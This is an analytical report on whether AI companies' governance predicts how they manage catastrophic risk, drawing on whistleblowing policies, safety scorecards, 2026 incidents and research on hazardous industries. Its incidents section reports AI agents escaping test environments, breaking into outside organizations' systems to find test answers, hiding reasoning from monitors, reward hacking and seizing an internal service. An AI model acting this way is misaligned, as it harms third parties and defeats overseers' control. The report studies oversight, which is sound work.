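OpenAI has offered staff an anonymous reporting line since April 2024. OpenAI (2026) says its *Raising Concerns Policy* also confirms their right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, which answer to management, handle possible violations, and the company may share some issues with the board's Audit Committee. A report about a misleading safety test would therefore go first to colleagues of the accused managers, unless the employee went straight to a director or a government agency.

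The policy still forbids staff from revealing trade secrets, unless the law protects the disclosure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who work on catastrophic risk when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to act. METR is an independent evaluator and so is none of these, which means an employee who tells it more than the company has authorized probably cannot rely on that law. This gap is significant because evaluators can understand a technical warning that a regulator might miss.

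A case at Meta, which also develops advanced AI, shows that exit agreements can still silence former employees. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir criticizing the company's leaders. Meta went to arbitration over a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement, and an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. She reportedly faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta calls the book false and says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behavior.

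The memoir is mostly about politics, China and the conduct of executives, so the episode is weak evidence about how Meta tests its AI models. It is better evidence about how willing insiders are to speak publicly. Meta's AI researchers have seen the company enforce such a clause, while OpenAI's researchers know that their company gave up the practice. If fewer safety complaints come out of Meta, one reason may be that its former employees expect to be penalized for making them.

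### Whether dissent changes decisions

Testimony about fear and retaliation would matter less if staff could still change what their company does. In October 2026 they seemed able to, at least on policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reports that Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had criticized. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation toward working with lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

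An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate, but that the rapid progress of its own technology drove its positions. Sources close to the companies also pointed to the political backlash against AI, which made some regulation look inevitable. Staff pressure, technical progress and the backlash all pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much the researchers achieved. The canceled donation is the clearest case of their influence, because staff had objected to that particular group.

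AI researchers have power over management because they are scarce. The best can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. This pressure does constrain management, but unevenly. A company that fears losing its top model-builders may care much less about losing a junior evaluator, who is more likely to have seen a troubling test result. Researchers would also have less leverage if AI systems took over more of the research.

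Curi's examples show researchers influencing donations and legislation, not safety decisions about models. A company that yields to its researchers on the former might still overrule them on a release date.

### Staff fears about unreleased models

By late November, concern had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

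Employees with direct knowledge told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. But in September, Coxon had said that executives privately expressed the same fears as their staff, and Marks had said that concern rose with seniority. If Coxon and Marks are right, leaders know the danger and proceed anyway, so giving them better information would do little. It would help if Mills's sources are right, because leaders may then not know the danger.

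OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Such a delay is a more reliable sign of concern than a statement, because it costs money, but the only evidence for this one is Anthropic's own account.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and some may not have been employees. VandeHei and Allen, who also write for Axios, had been talking to dozens of insiders for months, so their sources and Mills's may overlap. These reports establish that there is serious alarm inside both companies, but not how common it is or whether it is more common at one than the other.

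### What surveys could add, and what exists

No published survey compares safety culture across the leading AI companies. The closest attempt is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, working with Coventry University. AIWI asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they might raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company evaluates reports. AIWI has promised a report, but its survey page gives no results, response rate or number of participants.

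Even a full report would be of limited use for comparing companies, because AIWI says it will not rank them and respondents need not name their employer. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by recruiting through known contacts and asking trivia that only insiders should know. Nervous employees might notice that it promises to collect no metadata but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

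The larger problem is that the employees who choose to answer may not be representative. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 distrust its safety decisions. If 30% of the distrustful employees respond to a survey and only 5% of the others do, 60 of the 100 responses will come from distrustful employees, and the survey would show 60% distrust when the true figure is 20%. An invitation from a whistleblower charity could easily produce such a difference in response rates.

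In a 2023 survey, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 proposed safety practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model. The result shows that experts inside and outside the industry shared a view of good practice, but it does not show which companies followed it.

Petitions provide larger numbers. Curi counted more than 1,000 employees of several companies who signed the call for pacing. But a petition records only the people who agree, and they sign it publicly. Even Sutskever signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, days after voting to dismiss him.

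## Evidence from company scorecards

Staff testimony is rarely a fair way to compare companies, because the number of people who speak to outsiders, and their reasons for doing so, vary by company. Scorecards reduce this problem by applying the same questions to every company. Three recent scoring exercises cover most of the leading AI developers, so they allow a rough test of whether companies with better governance also manage risk better. In place of actual outcomes, the exercises assess the thoroughness of a company's testing, its record of keeping promises, and the content of its safety framework.

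### Who scores what, and from which documents

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Up to June 3, 2026, institute staff gathered evidence on nine companies from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven outside experts, most of them professors, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

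The grade for Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can raise concerns safely in practice. Only the last of these deals directly with conduct, so the grade mainly measures structure. No item covers whether executives give directors accurate safety information.

The Risk Assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing, independent review, and rewards for finding flaws. Reviewers are supposed to grade tests that companies have run, not ones they have only promised. The grade is therefore a reasonable proxy for one part of risk management, but it leaves out monitoring of internal use and decisions to delay a model.

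*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The scores are only a rough measure of how companies manage catastrophic risk, since at least nine of the questions are about watermarking, privacy, child protection, education and similar subjects.

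In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only companies' written plans. They scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18%. But companies do not always do what they promise in their frameworks. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limitations, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

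The choice of documents can change a company's ranking. Stelling and colleagues rank Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The Index, which also covers testing and research, ranks DeepMind higher, with an overall grade of C to Meta's D+.

### The correlation in the 2026 Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades but not the correlation between them, which is easy to calculate. On its scale, a B is 3.0, a C+ is 2.3, a C is 2.0, and so on down to 0 for an F.

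| Company | Governance and Accountability | As a number | Risk Assessment | As a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 3.0 | C+ | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.0 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 1.7 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.3 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.7 | F | 0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0 | F | 0 |
| xAI | F | 0 | D- | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | F | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0 | F | 0 |

The governance numbers average 0.97 and the risk numbers 0.99. Multiplying each company's distance from one average by its distance from the other, and adding up the nine results, gives 8.50. The squared distances add up to 9.66 for governance and 9.25 for risk. The correlation is therefore:

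r = 8.50 ÷ √(9.66 × 9.25) = 0.90

This correlation is very high (a perfect one would be 1), but it mostly reflects a gap between two groups of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do relatively well on both measures, five companies do badly on both, and Meta falls in between.

Within each group, companies with better governance grades do not have better risk grades. The three leaders have governance grades of B, C and C-, but all three have a C+ for Risk Assessment. Among the five weakest companies the correlation is −0.25, because Alibaba Cloud has the only governance grade above F and xAI has the only risk grade above F. The governance grades therefore don't help distinguish risk management among the leaders, which is often the comparison people want. Rounding hides small differences in Risk Assessment, but the institute places OpenAI first, ahead of Anthropic, which has the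 best governance grade.

### Why a correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence

The same panel gave both grades, so the halo effect could explain much of the correlation. If reviewers' general opinions of the companies accounted for 90% of the variation in each grade, the correlation would be about 0.9 even if governance and testing were otherwise unrelated. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the correlation holds when different reviewers grade the two domains.

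Governance grades are also no more closely correlated with grades for Risk Assessment, the domain that covers testing, than most of the other grades are. Risk Assessment has a correlation of 0.95 with Safety Frameworks, 0.94 with Information Sharing, and 0.91 with Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The exception is Current Harms, at 0.60. That grade relies partly on benchmark tests by outside researchers, so a reviewer's general impression has less influence on it.

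Stelling and colleagues did more to separate the scores. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and another made the first assessment of risk identification, analysis and treatment. Two more then reviewed everything. The correlation between a company's governance score and the average of its other three scores is 0.64, but it falls to 0.27 without Anthropic and OpenAI. Even the higher correlation shows only that companies with detailed plans for governance tend to have detailed plans for the other three areas.

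Differences in disclosure may distort the Index even more than the halo effect does. The institute's staff score the quality of whistleblowing policies against 29 items, which should limit the influence of general impressions. Yet those scores have a correlation of 0.97 with Risk Assessment grades. The staff give a zero wherever they find no information, so a company that publishes little and ignores the survey will score badly however good its private arrangements are. The lack of information will also lower its Risk Assessment grade.

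A partial correlation estimates the link between two things while holding a third constant. Holding the Information Sharing grade constant reduces the correlation between governance and Risk Assessment from 0.90 to 0.07. This estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only nine companies, and it may overcorrect, because a company that tests its models well has more to publish. Even so, the Index offers little evidence that governance is linked to testing except through openness.

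Raters who rely on disclosure can also miss changes that companies keep quiet. In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider the public as well as shareholders. In July 2025 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI a C- for governance, the same grade as OpenAI. They may have credited xAI with the status it had given up, since the change became public only that August. In the December 2025 edition xAI got a D.

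Company size, an obvious confounder, does not explain the pattern well. Apple came last in the White House study, and Alibaba and Meta have worse grades than Anthropic despite being much larger. Investment in advanced models may matter more. The six highest scorers in the White House study all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and membership probably helped them on the questions about sharing information.

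National regulation could also affect both grades. China has no binding rules on testing for catastrophic risks, and its companies rely less on voluntary policies, so they have less reason to publish test results or governance documents. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, which could raise both grades for companies there. But these differences account for little of the correlation, which is still 0.90 without the three Chinese companies and 0.88 without the French company Mistral.

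A more basic problem is that reviewers graded governance and testing in the same round, from evidence with the same cutoff date, so the correlation cannot show which came first.

### Governance grades and later changes in testing

Earlier editions allow a better test, because if governance predicts risk management, companies with good governance grades in one edition should tend to improve their risk grades by the next. The *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, covered six companies, and later editions added more. The table shows the correlation between the two grades within each edition, and between the governance grade and the change in the risk grade by the following edition.

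| Edition | Companies | Governance and risk in the same edition | Governance and the later change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 0.90 | No later edition yet |

The figures in the last column are all close to zero, so better governance grades were not followed by greater improvements in testing. The correlation between governance grades in December 2025 and risk grades in July 2026 is −0.16 when the December risk grade is held constant, so having less room to improve does not seem to explain the result for companies with high risk grades.

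These results are also only weak evidence against a link. The editions are only five to seven months apart, which may be too short for a new committee or reporting channel to affect testing. Grading standards also seem to have shifted. Risk grades rose at six of seven companies between July and December 2025, then fell at six of eight by July 2026. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, went from D+ to F, back to D+, and then to F again. Its testing is unlikely to have changed that much in 19 months. Panel membership changed, and in July 2025 the governance grade also covered lobbying.

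Using separate scorecards for governance and testing avoids having the same panel grade both. Stelling and colleagues scored governance in 2025 for five companies whose testing the Index panel graded in July 2026. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.53, which could easily be due to chance with only five companies. Google DeepMind's framework scored 12% for governance and Anthropic's scored 49%, yet both companies later received a C+ for Risk Assessment. Firmly establishing whether governance predicts risk management would require far more companies than any of these scorecards covers.

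### OpenAI's high scores

OpenAI fits the warning-sign argument poorly. No AI company has had a more public conflict over its governance, yet OpenAI came first in the White House study and finished one percentage point behind Anthropic in the study of safety frameworks. It also scores highest on Risk Assessment in the 2026 Index, where reviewers praised the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers.

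Skeptics can take this as evidence that public conflict is a poor guide to risk management. Tests for dangerous capabilities require money and staff time, so OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment reflects more than good intentions. The crisis of 2023 may even have helped, since the board later created a safety committee and a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI's governance grade rose from D+ in December 2024 to C in July 2026, the second-highest of the nine companies. By the Index's criteria, OpenAI therefore fits the idea that governance predicts risk management, and it looks like an exception only to people who judge its governance by the conflicts.

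People who distrust OpenAI can reply that the scores reward publication, and that scandal forced the company to publish more. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index with a full public whistleblowing policy, which the Future of Life Institute counted in its favor. It had published the policy only after the press revealed its restrictions on criticizing the company, so a governance failure contributed to its better score.

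In the White House study, Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures, so criticism from insiders could not affect the scores. One question is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Jan Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities well before the study's cutoff, but his complaint could not lower the company's score.

OpenAI's critics also worry more about whether its leaders hide or override test results than about whether the company runs tests. The Future of Life Institute shares some of this concern and recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group and assess a model's risks before staff use it widely. OpenAI had disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." Good governance grades don't guarantee restraint either, since the institute reports that the four companies with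 the highest grades have all weakened or dropped their pause pledges.

A single counterexample cannot refute a claim about what usually happens. Suppose half of all companies show a warning sign, half manage risk badly, and the correlation between the sign and bad management is 0.45. About 28% of the companies with the sign would still manage risk well, and OpenAI could be one of them.

The scores are evidence against the broad prediction that a company with OpenAI's history will neglect testing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its leaders will act on a bad test result when a valuable model is ready for release.

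## Evidence from conduct under pressure: the 2026 incidents and the weakened pause pledges

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that models they were testing had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI also found that its Astra model might have crossed the company's highest danger threshold. Because companies with different governance faced similar events within a few weeks, their responses are the closest thing yet to a test of whether governance predicts how a company manages catastrophic risk.

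The substitute outcomes are whether a company had an incident, how it handled it, and whether it slowed down when that was expensive. These are better measures than scorecard grades because they involve real decisions. But the incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had detected the breach without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days after the announcement.

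Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests. On July 30 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. The UK government's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

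Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. More cases involving OpenAI emerged that month. Koch lists a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies.

The table compares OpenAI's Hugging Face breach with Anthropic's four incidents, which the two companies have described at length.

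| | OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic: fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11–13 | April at the earliest | January |
| Who found it | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | Anthropic, in a search of old test records | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR |
| Time before the company knew | About a week | About three months for the earliest | About seven months |
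| Time from discovery to publication | One day | Six days | Between one and six weeks |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic, its testing contractor Irregular, and METR | Anthropic and METR |
| What changed | Stricter isolation of tests, wider monitoring, new rules on when to stop a test | Live blocking of escape attempts, new requirements for outside testers | A much wider search of records |

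### Whether a company had an incident

The Future of Life Institute's governance grades for these four companies range from B to D+, but all four had an incident, so whether a company had one cannot correlate with its grade.

Counting incidents would not help much either. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. A company that ran ten times as many tests with the same care would expect ten times as many incidents, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many tests each company ran. Anthropic would also have had no incidents on record if it had not looked for them. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing.

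The incidents also differed in kind. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that the company had tried to seal. Anthropic's models had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, and nobody had checked. OpenAI's breach was more alarming because of what it showed a model can do, but Anthropic's mistake was more elementary, so counting the two as equal would be misleading.

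### How the companies handled their incidents

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its models within about a week, while Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. The difference was partly luck. According to OpenAI's technical report, its investigation began with an alert triggered by its agents' separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems. When investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials, Hugging Face had already announced a matching breach. Anthropic had no such clues, and its incidents took place in a contractor's test environment.

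Anthropic did better than OpenAI at disclosing incidents that outsiders didn't yet know about. It notified the affected organizations three days after identifying the first three incidents and published three days after that. OpenAI published one day after making the connection, but by then Hugging Face had gone public and called in law enforcement. Koch writes that in a later case OpenAI kept quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found the incident. Altman has conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

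But Anthropic risked less by being open than it seems. OpenAI had already gone first and faced the initial reaction, and Anthropic's July post listed several ways in which its incidents were different.

Both companies' first accounts were too favorable to them. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Two days later Brockman dodged reporters' questions about the breach, according to Fortune (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short next update with the victim's much fuller report. OpenAI's eventual technical report was far more candid and described warning signs going back to May.

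Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (making models behave as intended), but it largely withdrew that claim in September. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. It also said it should not have made "such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Both companies deserve credit for correcting the record, but an assessment based on their first week's statements would have rated them too highly.

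OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR. OpenAI announced on July 29 that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, would assess its models' behavior and publish their own findings. Anthropic's agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The two companies' arrangements look similar on paper, although OpenAI later fired METR's technical contact for the investigation.

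Anthropic's work with METR, an outside evaluator, also produced some of the best evidence that formal oversight can make a practical difference. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of test records that contained the fourth incident. Staff found them only while assembling material METR had requested, before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

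Neither company clearly handled its incidents better. Anthropic has the better governance grade, which fits its readiness to disclose but not its slow detection. With only two companies to compare, even a consistent advantage could have come from the circumstances of each incident.

### Warnings that never reached the top

OpenAI's technical report describes two events in the weeks before the breach. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents in an unplanned way. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability, and the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

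In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders repaired the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume on July 7, but the agents got out again the next day. According to the report, the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response."

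Nothing in this sequence suggests that an executive hid test results from the directors. The people who misread the warnings worked far below the board, and an honest chief executive might have known no more than a dishonest one. This counts against treating a chief executive's candor with the board as a guide to every kind of failure. The incidents fit better with the conduct claim's point about safety culture, since someone on call had to decide whether an odd result justified stopping an expensive test. But the responders may have misjudged the danger, and there is no evidence that they were afraid to act.

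Under OpenAI's remedy, the safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes after the most serious alerts to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also defining who may stop a test and which behavior staff must report upward. According to the technical report, OpenAI's new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

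Anthropic had a similar weakness. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for too long. It also monitored only some high-risk tests live and generally checked a sample of records afterward for the rest.

METR reported in October that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had gaps in July. By August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the breach, used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

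### How four companies loosened their pause pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed commitments that could require them to abandon models they could not make safe (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*). Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

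Anthropic's pledge was the best known. Its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. According to GovAI, the policy originally allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

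On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Version 3.0 of its policy recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic says in it that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company still promises to delay some models, namely those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. The promise applies in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
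- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

No promise covers a close race against careless competitors, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that without a policy.

Anthropic's formal governance became stronger over the same months, so an assessment of structure alone would have shown steady improvement. According to Anthropic (2026), a March update gave staff more ways to report breaches of the policy. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

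OpenAI made its requirements conditional earlier, in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions have some value, especially the announcement, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

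Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It published version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments" and finds it unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement overall but says it still relies on internal judgment.

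In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The institute includes Meta among the companies that have retreated, but does not say in its summary when or how Meta changed its pledge. The evidence against Meta is therefore weaker than the evidence against Anthropic, whose old and new policies anyone can compare.

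### Competition or imitation

Four companies with quite different governance moved in the same direction, as the competition argument predicts. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed its move to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also argues in its policy that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

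But the companies may have influenced one another. GovAI notes that many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and it worried that others would treat the February revision as an excuse. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each company has a 90% chance of weakening its pledge if competition dominates and a 50% chance if governance matters more. If the four decide independently, the chance that all of them weaken their pledges is 66% in the first case and 6% in the second. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely at first should then be about 91% confident that competition dominates. If three of the companies copied the fourth, there was only one independent decision, and that confidence should be about 64%.

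Copying of Anthropic's 2026 revision cannot explain every weakened pledge, because OpenAI added its clause ten months earlier. OpenAI could have borrowed the idea from the exception Anthropic widened in 2024, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

The companies also loosened their pledges by different amounts. OpenAI's requirements apply unless it announces an exception. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them only if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do so or Anthropic has a clear lead. The company with the best governance grade therefore retreated further, at least on paper, which is some evidence against the structure claim.

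Anthropic's defenders can reply that it was honest about the change. Williams and Freund, in GovAI's analysis, had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to keep one that the company would not follow. They also accept Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards. However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Openness counts in Anthropic's favor on the conduct claim, but the public lost a protection that some people had relied on.

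### Delays and pauses

OpenAI's decision to pause work on valuable models in 2026 shows that competition does not decide everything. OpenAI confirmed in August that, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

Another delay involved OpenAI's Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold. It slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing work on its own model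 because of cybersecurity risks.

These decisions count against the idea that a company with OpenAI's history will ignore a bad test result. They were expensive, and OpenAI made at least one of them under a rule it had written more than a year earlier. It then dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to its own announcement.

The August pauses are limited evidence of restraint. They lasted only weeks and followed a public embarrassment. Anthropic was also pausing some of its higher-risk training at around the same time, so OpenAI may have lost little ground to one of its closest competitors. A pause while competitors continued training would be much better evidence.

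OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and by September 1 it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release. In a test OpenAI had built based on the Hugging Face breach, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra may have recognized the test. OpenAI also credits several long-running alignment projects for Astra's better behavior, so the delay may not have caused it.

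It is similarly hard to tell whether OpenAI's board had much to do with the pause. The company says it regularly briefed the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls and their effects, but the August announcement presents the pause as the company's own decision and does not mention the committee. Managers may have acted before the directors had to intervene, or the directors may have privately pressed them to pause.

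Anthropic had slowed some of its work before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, which had begun earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

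No public scandal forced these earlier decisions, so they are better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses that followed the breach. They were also more limited, because the April freeze applied to changes in the training tasks, not to training itself. Anthropic's account of them appeared on August 31, when the company had an obvious interest in showing it had been careful.

Anthropic discarded the training in the same month that it dropped its pause pledge, which suggests that a company that weakens its pledge does not necessarily become less cautious in its daily work. According to GovAI, Anthropic's February policy had also removed references to cyber operations, but the company still paused cybersecurity tests in July when it found that its models had reached the internet. At OpenAI, by contrast, the written rule on Critical models did apply, and it gave anyone who wanted to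 slow Astra a reason that management had already accepted.

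## Evidence from hazardous industries: nuclear power, chemical plants, hospitals and spaceflight

Accidents at refineries, at reactors and on spacecraft have killed people, and researchers have spent decades studying whether the organizations responsible had shown warning signs. The substitute outcomes in this research are workplace injuries, reactor shutdowns, medication errors and disasters. Most of these are real failures rather than ratings or promises, which is an improvement on the scorecards. But they happened at other kinds of organization, so the findings apply to AI companies only if those companies are similar enough to organizations such as refineries.

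### Does safety climate predict accidents or reflect them?

Researchers usually measure safety culture through staff surveys. These capture what they call safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of how their employer handles safety.

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies. Work groups and sites with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39. The correlation was only −0.14 for individual workers' perceptions, perhaps because one person's view reflects that person as much as the workplace. The group-level link was at least as strong when researchers took injuries from official records, so it does not seem to come from unhappy workers exaggerating both the poor safety climate and the injuries.

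Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. Many of the others measured safety climate after the accidents had happened. Workers who have just seen a colleague injured will probably rate their employer poorly, and that alone could produce a correlation between poor safety climate and accidents.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, therefore separated the studies by whether they measured safety climate or injuries first. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, while injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with later safety climate. With about ten studies on each side, the difference is too small to mean much, but the results suggest that these surveys reflect past accidents at least as well as they predict future ones. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites both meta-analyses and calls safety climate "a robust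 predictor of safety outcomes", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Beus and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with later injuries could range from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace.

One part of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety, predicted injuries better. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30, while earlier injuries had a weaker correlation with that belief (−0.22). This gives some support to the conduct claim, since it concerns how leaders treat safety rather than which committees they have. The evidence is still modest. If poor commitment and a bad injury record each occur half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9, which would raise a one-in-three suspicion to 48%.

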